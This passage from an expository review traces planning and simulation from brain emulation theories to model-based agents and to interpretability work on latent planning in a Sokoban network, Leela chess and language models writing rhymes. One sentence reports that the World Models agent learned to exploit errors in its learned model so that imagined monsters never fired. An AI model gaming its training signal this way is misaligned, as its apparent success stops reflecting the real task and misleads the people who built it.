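Latash and Feldman, and separately Ramesh Balasubramaniam, doubt that the brain computes muscle forces. On their view, it sets the muscle lengths or joint angles at which muscles become active, and the movement emerges from the interaction of muscles, reflexes and surroundings. Grush replies that the emulation theory does not specify the format of commands. When someone points at a star, the reflexes in the spinal cord cannot detect whether the arm is on target, so a higher controller needs feedback. A prediction would help if that feedback is slow or unreliable, whatever form the command takes.

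It is also unclear whether one emulator could serve both movement and imagery. Donchin and Raz observe that guiding a movement requires a fast emulator that can be rough, while imagery requires an accurate one that can be slow. Grush considers the cerebellum a likely site for an emulator, but the evidence is mixed. Edward Hubbard and Vilayanur Ramachandran studied an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, which they attribute to a mistaken prediction of weight. To their healthy participants, a large 300 g can felt as heavy as a small one of about 151 g. The illusion was weaker than normal in five of seven patients with cerebellar damage, and one of them, who had damage on only one side, at first lacked it completely in the affected hand. But Catherine Reed and colleagues report that patients with cerebellar atrophy have no selective difficulty with motor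 imagery, whereas patients with Parkinson's disease do.

Grush answers that the brain may contain many emulators and need not use one for every task. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because failing to find an emulator in one place or task is then only weak evidence against it.

### Simulation by association

The physiologist Germund Hesslow's simulation theory explains simulated sensory feedback without adding an emulator. In *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, Hesslow (2012) assumes that the brain can prepare an action but suppress it, and that it can activate its sensory areas without input from the senses. He links the two with a third assumption, that preparing an action evokes, through learned association, the perception that usually follows it.

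Suppose an animal often makes response R₁ in situation S₁, and this regularly leads to situation S₂. Once the animal has learned this regularity, preparing R₁ in S₁ is enough to evoke a perception of S₂. That perception can prompt a second covert response, which evokes a third perception, and the chain can continue indefinitely. Such a chain is called a rollout here. Its steps can be large. Someone can imagine going to Paris and immediately picture the Eiffel Tower, without imagining the journey.

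Hesslow avoids the idea of an internal model because he thinks it appears to explain more than it does. He accepts that learned associations could explain how a brain builds an internal model, if the model is only a pattern of connection strengths that gives correct outputs. But he insists that simulation takes place in the mechanisms that normally produce movement and perception, not in a separate system. He also admits that there is little direct evidence for the third assumption, on which the prediction of consequences depends. One piece of indirect evidence is that people predict more accurately how far a glass of water can tilt before it spills if they imagine tilting it themselves.

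Hesslow's associations function as an emulator. They take a situation and a prepared action and return the next perception. Because the situation is part of the input, they can give different results for a "d" and a "b". They closely resemble Grush's look-up table. The remaining dispute is whether a dedicated model makes the prediction or the circuits for acting and perceiving do, and a brain could use both. Svensson, Morse and Ziemke, in *Neural Pathways of Embodied Simulation*, propose forward models in the cerebellum for predicting the body and anticipation in the neocortex for predicting the environment. A simulating system must therefore compute a forward mapping, at least roughly, but it does not need a separate part to do so.

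Barbara Webb uses the fly to consider how rough the mapping can be. To cancel the effects of its own turn exactly, the fly would have to predict how its wings will turn its body and how its eyes will respond to the particular scene. Such a small brain seems unlikely to do all this, and a signal scaled to the strength of the turn may be good enough. Locusts have an even simpler signal, which runs from motor areas and inhibits sensory ones. Webb sees a continuum from such signals to detailed models, and considers whether a true internal model must also be able to run offline for planning. This would be a useful criterion for artificial networks too, since a signal that only damps the input carries no information about where an action would lead.

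### Machines with an emulator built in

Engineers have built systems that clearly contain an emulator. An early one was Murphy, a robot that Bartlett Mel described in 1988. It had a three-jointed arm and a camera that fed a grid of 64 by 64 units. As the arm moved, each unit learned to predict its next input from the activity of its neighbours and the motor command. Murphy could then disconnect the arm and camera and move the image of the arm with the usual commands. When the imagined arm hit an obstacle, Murphy backed it up and tried another way. Once Murphy had found a clear path, it carried out the whole movement in one go with the real arm.

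Murphy predicted the next picture. Mark Wexler argues that this works only in special cases, because the same picture and the same command can lead to many next pictures, depending on the three-dimensional shape of what is in view. Many later systems predict a more abstract state instead.

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, learned a model of its environment and used it for background planning between real steps. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind introduced imagination-augmented agents, which ran rollouts through a learned model while deciding what to do. Another network learned to interpret the rollouts, which helped the agents cope with an inaccurate model. *World Models*, by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018), compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers and predicted the next list. In one experiment, an agent learned to dodge fireballs by training entirely within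 these predictions. It also learned to exploit errors in the model by moving in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing, so Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random to discourage this.

The states that MuZero predicts during its search don't have to contain a picture of the board, because DeepMind trained the model only to predict rewards, values and moves from them. Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its policy on imagined sequences of about 15 steps and uses a value function to estimate later rewards, which limits the effect of drift. When Dreamer acts, it follows the trained policy without running new rollouts.

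In all these systems the designers know where the emulator is, what goes into it and when the rest of the program calls it. They can record every imagined action and its predicted result, then take the action and compare the prediction with what happens. They can also shorten the rollouts, replace the emulator with a worse one or remove it, and measure how the agent's choices change. From the records they can see which moves MuZero considered, but its predicted states may be as hard to interpret as any other activations.

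An ordinary network provides no such record. If training has produced a forward mapping, that mapping may share weights and activations with the network's other computations, much as Hesslow supposes for the brain. A network designed without a separate emulator may therefore still simulate, but researchers have to find the mapping before they can test what it does.

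## Do game-playing networks learn to plan without being given a planner?

Researchers have made some progress towards finding such a mapping in two game-playing networks, one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and one that plays chess. Neither network writes any reasoning, so any planning it does is covert, and neither is given a search procedure like MuZero's to plan with.

### Sokoban and a network that repeats its computation

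In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of walls and open floor and must push every box onto a target. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck there and the level is lost. The harm from a careless early push may appear only many moves later. The levels discussed here have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets.

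Guez and colleagues designed the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) for *An investigation of model-free planning*. Each of its three layers has a memory of 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using small sets of weights, called kernels, that are the same everywhere on the board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move.

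The network learned by reinforcement alone, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for each step. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels. Imagination-augmented agents, which have a built-in simulator, solved 84 per cent under the same conditions.

### Extra thinking steps

Varying how much the DRC computes before its first move is the counterpart of timing a person's imagined movements. Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running, and it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found a gain of 4.7 per cent from six thinking steps. Performance declined slightly beyond sixteen. Levels that the network solved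 only with more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions.

One would expect this if the network works through a route piece by piece. But the number of thinking steps was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. If the network searches, it does so differently from A*.

To meet Pylyshyn's objection, researchers have to check that the extra computation is used to plan the route. Bush and colleagues applied their probes during the pause and found that predictions of the agent's later steps and pushes became more accurate over five thinking steps, or fifteen runs through the layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the planned route also grew longer. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no pause, which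 often made the level unsolvable. At least part of the extra computation is evidently used for planning.

The agent also creates its own pauses. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box. Every step reduces the reward, so one would expect training to remove this habit unless it helped. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75 per cent of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of looping.

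The loops therefore seem to give the network more time to compute, much as rats pause at junctions in a maze they haven't yet mastered. The network could do this without representing that it is stalling. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop scored only 31, where 100 is perfect and always answering "yes" scores about 13.

A network can form a readable plan without repeated computation. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. A probe could decode future pushes from it about as well as from the DRC. The ResNet computed its plan from scratch in each forward pass, mostly in the early and middle layers, and the plan did not improve from one move to the next.

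### Reading and redirecting the plan

Each of Bush and colleagues' main probes reads only the activations at a single square. Combined across a whole board, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, a probe correctly identified over 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened. These results establish claim 1, that the activations carry information about later actions.

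To test whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent to walk, it took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer changed. When the routes were for a box, the intervention worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Adding random patterns of similar size worked in at most about a third of cases.

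The "never" patterns describe squares the agent has not reached, yet they affect which way it sets off. This is good evidence for claim 2 but weaker evidence of prediction, because the directional pattern also pushes the agent towards the long route, as steering towards "left" would in the corridor.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on ordinary hard levels, changing the planned direction of one push at a time. It worked in 49 per cent of attempts. Many of the failures seemed to involve pushes that would obviously leave a box stuck. When the researchers instead counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck in this way, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. The network apparently resisted a push because of where it would lead, which would support claim 3, but a simple learned rule against pushing boxes up to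 walls could produce the same resistance.

They also looked for evidence that the network holds several plans at once and assigns each a value. They found evidence of neither, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. Closer study of the weights changed part of this account.

### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan can be read without a probe. They inspected all of the network's 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, most of which store moves in particular directions. A high number on a square in a "push right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will be pushed right. When they repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network solved 58 per cent fewer levels. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the number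 of levels solved by only about 10 per cent.

A simplified example shows how the network builds a path. Take a row of squares with a box in square 2 and a target in square 6. The box has to be pushed right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. Let r(x) be the number on square x in the "push right" channel. Kernels that detect boxes and targets make r(2) positive, because a box is there, and r(5) positive, because a push from square 5 would reach the target. Two further kernels, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then spread these values with some weight w:

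forward: r(x+1) increases by w × r(x)

backward: r(x) increases by w × r(x+1)

The forward kernel raises r(3) and the backward kernel raises r(4), which completes the path. The forward kernel matches the game's rules, since a box pushed right from square 2 lands in square 3. Other kernels extend a path around corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

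Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing. The extension kernels also carry these values back along the path, which is how the network drops dead ends. In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and then ran into another wall. The negative values travelled back and weakened the plan at the junction, and the other branch grew instead and met the path coming from the box.

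Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative values near the second wall positive. The network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall. This intervention comes close to overwriting the predicted result of a rejected action, as in the corridor test.

They repeated the intervention across 512 levels and measured how often it stopped the plan on the neighbouring square from weakening. It worked in 85 per cent of cases in long-term channels, which cover moves from about ten to fifty steps away. In short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps and where negative values also have other uses, it worked in 49 per cent.

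The two kinds of channel let the network plan different pushes from the same square. Suppose one box must go right from a square and another must later go down from it. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel until the first is complete, then moves it to a short-term one. While the later push is in the long-term channel, the short-term channel for the first push inhibits it. This combines two of the explanations for why an imagined movement doesn't reach the muscles. The later push is in a channel that has little effect on the next move, and a separate signal suppresses it.

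When a box can take either of two routes, the short-term channels compete. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the activations before the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore represent rival plans at the same time and choose between them, contrary to the tentative conclusion reached in 2024.

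The network's way of choosing between routes is less like textbook planning. Each step reduces the training reward by 0.1, so a good evaluation would favour short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and the other of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and took the longer one. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, it took the shorter one. The network ordinarily prefers short routes because they connect sooner, so its choice depends more on which route connects first than on a calculation of reward.

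The mechanism extends paths one square at a time, which supports claim 4. It also meets claim 5 as worded in the scale, because the network compares alternatives and the comparison affects what it does. But the network compares paths only by whether they get through and how strongly and quickly they connect.

### Paths that fade on large boards

Because the kernels apply at every square, most of the network can run on a larger board than any it trained on. Only the last stage, which converts the memory into a move, needs an input of fixed size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with simple probes, and the network solved some levels with three to four times the usual area and number of boxes. But on levels where boxes have to travel along a zig-zag corridor, it solved every size up to 15 by 15 and none larger, however many thinking steps it had.

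The path channels explain the failure. In a 40-by-40 level, their activations weakened as the path grew, so the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. For example, if each square passed on 0.9 of the activation it received, the fifteenth would receive 0.9¹⁵, or about a fifth, of the original. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would increase the 0.9 to 1.08, so the signal would no longer fade.

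Taufeeque and colleagues made this change to the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory. With the factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 level it had previously failed, but the plan faded again on much larger levels. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. In the simplified example, a factor of 1.4 would make each square pass on 1.26 times what it received, so mistaken paths would grow as readily as correct ones.

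The repair is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because the researchers used that mechanism to choose which weights to change. It also shows that a rollout can fail without drifting. Sokoban involves no chance, and the kernels correctly represent where a push leads, but the plan's signal becomes too weak to guide the agent.

The researchers found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more networks that they trained separately. They cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the plan.

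### Leela without its search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and studied the policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. A slightly smaller version of this network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

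Leela's policy network contains no planner, but it was trained to imitate the output of searches run by an earlier version of Leela. It is therefore evidence about whether a network can learn look-ahead from examples of its results. The DRC learned only from rewards, so it is better evidence that a network can discover planning for itself.

Leela's policy network is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens. Each square has its own activations, and attention moves information between squares. The network cannot run extra passes, so it cannot be tested by giving it extra thinking steps. Evidence for look-ahead has to come from its activations.

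Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is Leela's follow-up. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4.

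### Three lines of evidence for look-ahead

The researchers began with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the winning move in Leela's evaluation but hardly changed the weaker network's output. They used the weaker network to rule out obvious changes, which would have affected both networks. They then patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

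They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives to the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which matter for obvious reasons. In the rook example, Leela's choice of the knight move depends heavily on what it stores at h4.

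Next they investigated how this information reaches the first move. An attention head lets each square draw information from the others, with a weight for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

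Other heads carry information along the lines on which pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, but left that square's connection to the starting square intact. In 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

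The third line of evidence is a probe. Given the square where Leela's first move lands, it predicted where the third move lands with 92 per cent accuracy, using the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

The probe supports claim 1, and the patching shows that information about a later move affects the present choice, as claim 2 requires. The rook heads are the best evidence for claim 3, because they seem to compute what a rook would do from a square it has not yet reached. But Jenner and colleagues did not show that, with the position held fixed, the represented result changes with the move being considered.

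Pattern recognition is another possible explanation, and a less demanding one. Many chess combinations follow familiar patterns, such as giving up a knight on one square to allow checkmate on another. A network that recognised such a pattern in the current position would store information on both squares and connect them, without working out the moves in between.

The opponent's reply should help decide between these explanations, because a rollout has to include it. Patching the landing square of that reply, the second move, had no comparable effect, and the researchers are unsure why. The reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and suppressing it does not necessarily make the first move look worse.

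Their selection of puzzles also matters here. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, usually because Leela has sacrificed a piece. The figure was 47 per cent in the original collection. When the two squares differed, the effects were generally much weaker, and in the layer-12 head, deleting the single weight had less effect than deleting all the others. The head may therefore specialise in sacrifices. The findings cover only difficult tactical positions that Leela solves, so they do not show how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. The researchers also did not identify the algorithm.

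### Longer lines and rival moves

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines and to positions with two promising first moves. Information about the fifth move often affected the choice of the first. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, and patching had a small effect, so seven moves seem to be near the limit. One would expect a network with a fixed number of layers to fail first on the most distant moves.

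The layer-12 head also carried information from the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves. It responded to similar arrangements of squares whether they occurred early or late in the line. This could mean that Leela applies one look-ahead operation repeatedly, which would support claim 4, or that it has learned a pattern general enough to match at several points. Cruz concludes that the evidence cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Probes could also read the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves still had little direct effect, so only claim 1 is secure for them.

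To study competing lines of play, Cruz selected about 600 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves substantial probability each. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line. Leela therefore represents more than one continuation, and information about a later move supports the particular first move that leads to it.

This is partial evidence for claim 5. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so weakening the case for one move raises the probability of the other. Leela could assess each line separately and compare them only when it converts its scores into probabilities. That comparison would still affect the move, but it would be simpler than a search that uses what it finds in one line to decide whether to explore another.

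### Has anyone found a separable transition model?

The DRC's extension kernels do part of what the transition function f does. Each direction has its own channels, and the forward kernels for "right" and "down" send activation to different squares, so the represented result depends on the action. Negative values at walls make the result depend on the board too. Together with the wall intervention, this is reasonable evidence for claim 3. Taufeeque and colleagues describe what they found as components of a transition model.

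The kernels compute the next position of only one box or the agent, whereas a full transition function would return the whole board after the push, including any route that the moved box now blocks. The backward kernels start from a desired result and find the push that would produce it, which is the reverse of what an emulator does. The network therefore joins forward chains, which resemble rollouts, to chains that run back from the goal, and it extends many chains at once.

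Researchers also cannot separate the transition model from the rest of the planner, because the weights that encode where a push leads also extend the path and help to prune it. This is closer to Hesslow's account of the brain than to Grush's, which posits a separate emulator.

In Leela, the attention heads that follow how pieces move encode something similar about the rules of chess. They are spread through all 15 layers and probably also serve simpler purposes, such as detecting which pieces are currently under attack. Nobody has shown that they produce a representation of the position after a candidate move. To show this, researchers would need to run the corridor test on Leela, replacing the predicted position after a rejected move with a more favourable one and checking that Leela then chooses that move.

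## Do language models choose later words before they write them?

A later word in a language model corresponds to a later move in chess. The model's basic training scores it only on the next token, so it could in principle write without choosing any word in advance. But some texts seem to require planning ahead. Writing "an" rules out "doctor" as the next word, and the second line of a couplet has to end on a rhyme.

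### Traces of later words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for information about later words in the activations of GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers copied one layer's activations at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt. They had tuned that prompt to draw out any information the activations held about later tokens. This method recovered later tokens with more than 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for guessing from how often one token follows another. They used only text where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable phrases. For the token after next, accuracy was 26 per cent when the model was less than 30 per cent confident of its next token, and 95 per cent when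 it was more than 90 per cent confident.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for why a model that learns to predict the next token would hold information about later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because a later token will need it, even if it doesn't help with the current prediction. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and this happens to be useful later.

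Wu and colleagues tested for pre-caching, in which a model prepares for later tokens at earlier positions, by changing how models were trained. Normally, an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, which encourages pre-caching. Their "myopic training" blocks these adjustments, so each position learns only to predict its own next token. In one artificial task, the model received a number x at every step and, at random steps, had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A normally trained model computed each sine as soon as it received the number and solved the task almost perfectly. A myopic model did little or no better than one that always answered zero.

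Myopic training did much less harm on ordinary text. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones.

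Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories. Their losses were 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability. But in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the features most useful for predicting tokens several places ahead tended to be those that mainly influence the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its task, according to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025). Models trained on artificial grammars mainly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held comparatively more information about later ones.

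Neither explanation settles whether a model has chosen a later word. A model can pre-cache a sine for later use without choosing an output. If a model has already chosen "accountant", representing that word helps it write "an" now, so the representation could develop as a breadcrumb and still work as a plan. To find out whether a model has chosen a later word, researchers have to change its representation of that word and see whether the words before it change.

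### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token each time, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

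To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLP layers that breaks their activity into 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then worked backwards from the output "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it. They found important features active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two words that would fit, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with the rhyme and the topic combining to favour "rabbit" only when the last word was due.

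The transcoder only approximates the model, so the researchers tested this account by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model could end the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the model end on "green", which doesn't rhyme, by suppressing both words and adding a "green" feature taken from another poem. This had an effect only at the line break, among the tokens where they tried it.

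They traced the word "like" in the same way. The "rabbit" features promoted features that normally come before comparisons, so the model seems to have written "like a" to get to "rabbit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" made it write "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as the word.

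Suppressing "rabbit" provides good evidence for claim 2, because it removed something the model had supplied itself, and both the ending and the words before it changed. It is less clear how often the model plans ahead like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the model may have had no plan, or it may have had one that the transcoder missed. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they describe in detail are cases where it succeeded. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

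### "An" before "accountant"

Outside researchers can run such tests on open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their definition of latent planning is close to claim 2 but also requires the earlier text to suit the later word.

In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, the model should complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active at "is" and that activated further features promoting "an". When they set these "accountant" features, and the equivalent features in other examples, to zero, "an" became less likely. When they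 multiplied the features by five in examples the model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help.

Intermediate features help the "accountant" features promote "an". The effect became much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, which left only the direct influence that could come from the two having similar directions in the activations. The larger models also wrote "there is" instead of "there are" when a subtraction was about to leave one dog. This is hard to explain by saying that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, because "is 1 dog left" is unlikely to be a stock phrase. The smallest models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

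The ability did not extend to every similar task. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", Hanna and Ameisen found few features representing the upcoming noun, and changing those features had little effect. They think models learn to plan case by case, starting where planning most improves their predictions.

### Couplets in open models

A plan for a rhyme has to last for a whole line, much longer than the word or so needed for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave their models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but usually without a planned word like "rabbit". It showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. A few tokens before the end of that line, features for the approaching line end became active, and attention then brought in the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

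When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The wording of the next line also changed, but it didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model supply it while they steered it towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the altered wording.

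In a small minority of couplets, features for a word became active shortly before the word appeared. For example, features for "night" became active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the word naturally, as in "had a recurring dream". But even for the largest model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs made sense and contained both the word and a lead-in adapted to it.

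In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that implicit planning is universal and present in models with only one billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between its average activations for the two rhymes and added it at a single token at the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

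Steering a model towards a different rhyme could also change the words before it. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words in such lines were related to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the earlier words were unrelated to the rhyme, the model's word should have the right sound only by chance. All the models produced the right sound more often than chance, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as normal lines favoured theirs. Steering also worked when models answered questions. Steering a model from "an eye" towards "a heart" changed its choice of article as well as its answer,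 and similar effects appeared in all 23 models.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where the rhyme information is and whether the model uses it there. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average, much better than probes on the words that followed the break. This advantage grew with model size. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

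Ma and Rui then used activation patching. If the first line ended in "fright", for example, they copied in activations from a run where it ended in "fear" and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63 per cent of samples. Patching the last word of the first line had a strong effect in earlier layers, but this dropped sharply around layer 30, where the effect of patching the line break rose. They traced the transfer to five attention heads, which together produced the other rhyme in 57 per cent of samples.

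No other model made this switch. When the researchers patched every layer at the line break, the other rhyme appeared in 67 per cent of samples from Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7 per cent from any other model. Patching every layer at the last word produced the other rhyme in 76 per cent of samples from Qwen3-32B and 75 per cent from Llama-3.1-70B. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five pairs of prompts (the 95 per cent interval around the 63 per cent runs from 48 to 78), but patching at the line break clearly had a larger effect in Gemma-3-27B than in any other model.

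### Why the conclusions differ

The studies largely agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer strongly there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and in the other models they had to steer at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui repeated their patching test with steering on the largest model of each family and got the same pattern. So the choice between steering and patching cannot by itself explain the dispute, which is mainly about what counts as a plan.

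Changing the rhyme by steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence that the model planned its rhyme. A model that improvises will attend back to that word near the end of the second line to find the sound to match. If researchers have altered the activations at "fright" to resemble those at "fear", the model will rhyme with "fear" even if it chose no word in advance. The equivalent in the corridor example would be altering the agent's record of where the food is.

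Better evidence has to come from the words in between, and here Hanna and Ameisen disagree with Maar and colleagues, although both teams studied Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model filled in the last word, which may have hidden a small effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so a small effect could be detected. But they removed only the last word, so a single adapted word, such as "golden" before "light", might be enough to beat chance.

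Both results would make sense if models usually prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words. That fits the phrase "in the night", and it fits Maar and colleagues' finding that two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B usually influence the output only towards the end of the line. In four couplets, these heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect at the point where the wording diverged.

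The tasks also differ in difficulty. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly, and they looked for any shift in the articles. Hanna and Ameisen didn't select their examples this way, and they counted how often a model wrote "an" when it should. These differences may help explain why Maar and colleagues find planning at one billion parameters while Hanna and Ameisen find reliable success only at 14 billion.

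Steering can also add information that the model would not have supplied. For example, the average over lines that rhyme with "night" may include topics related to night and light as well as the sound, and the average over questions with answers like "a heart" may include the article as well as the noun.

Maar and colleagues partly addressed this with a question about seven keys, four of which were lost. Gemma 3 27B normally answers such questions correctly, in this case with "are 3". Steering made it write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number directly, though it may have changed the verb separately. Even if the model can use an answer that researchers insert, it may not normally use its own answer the same way.

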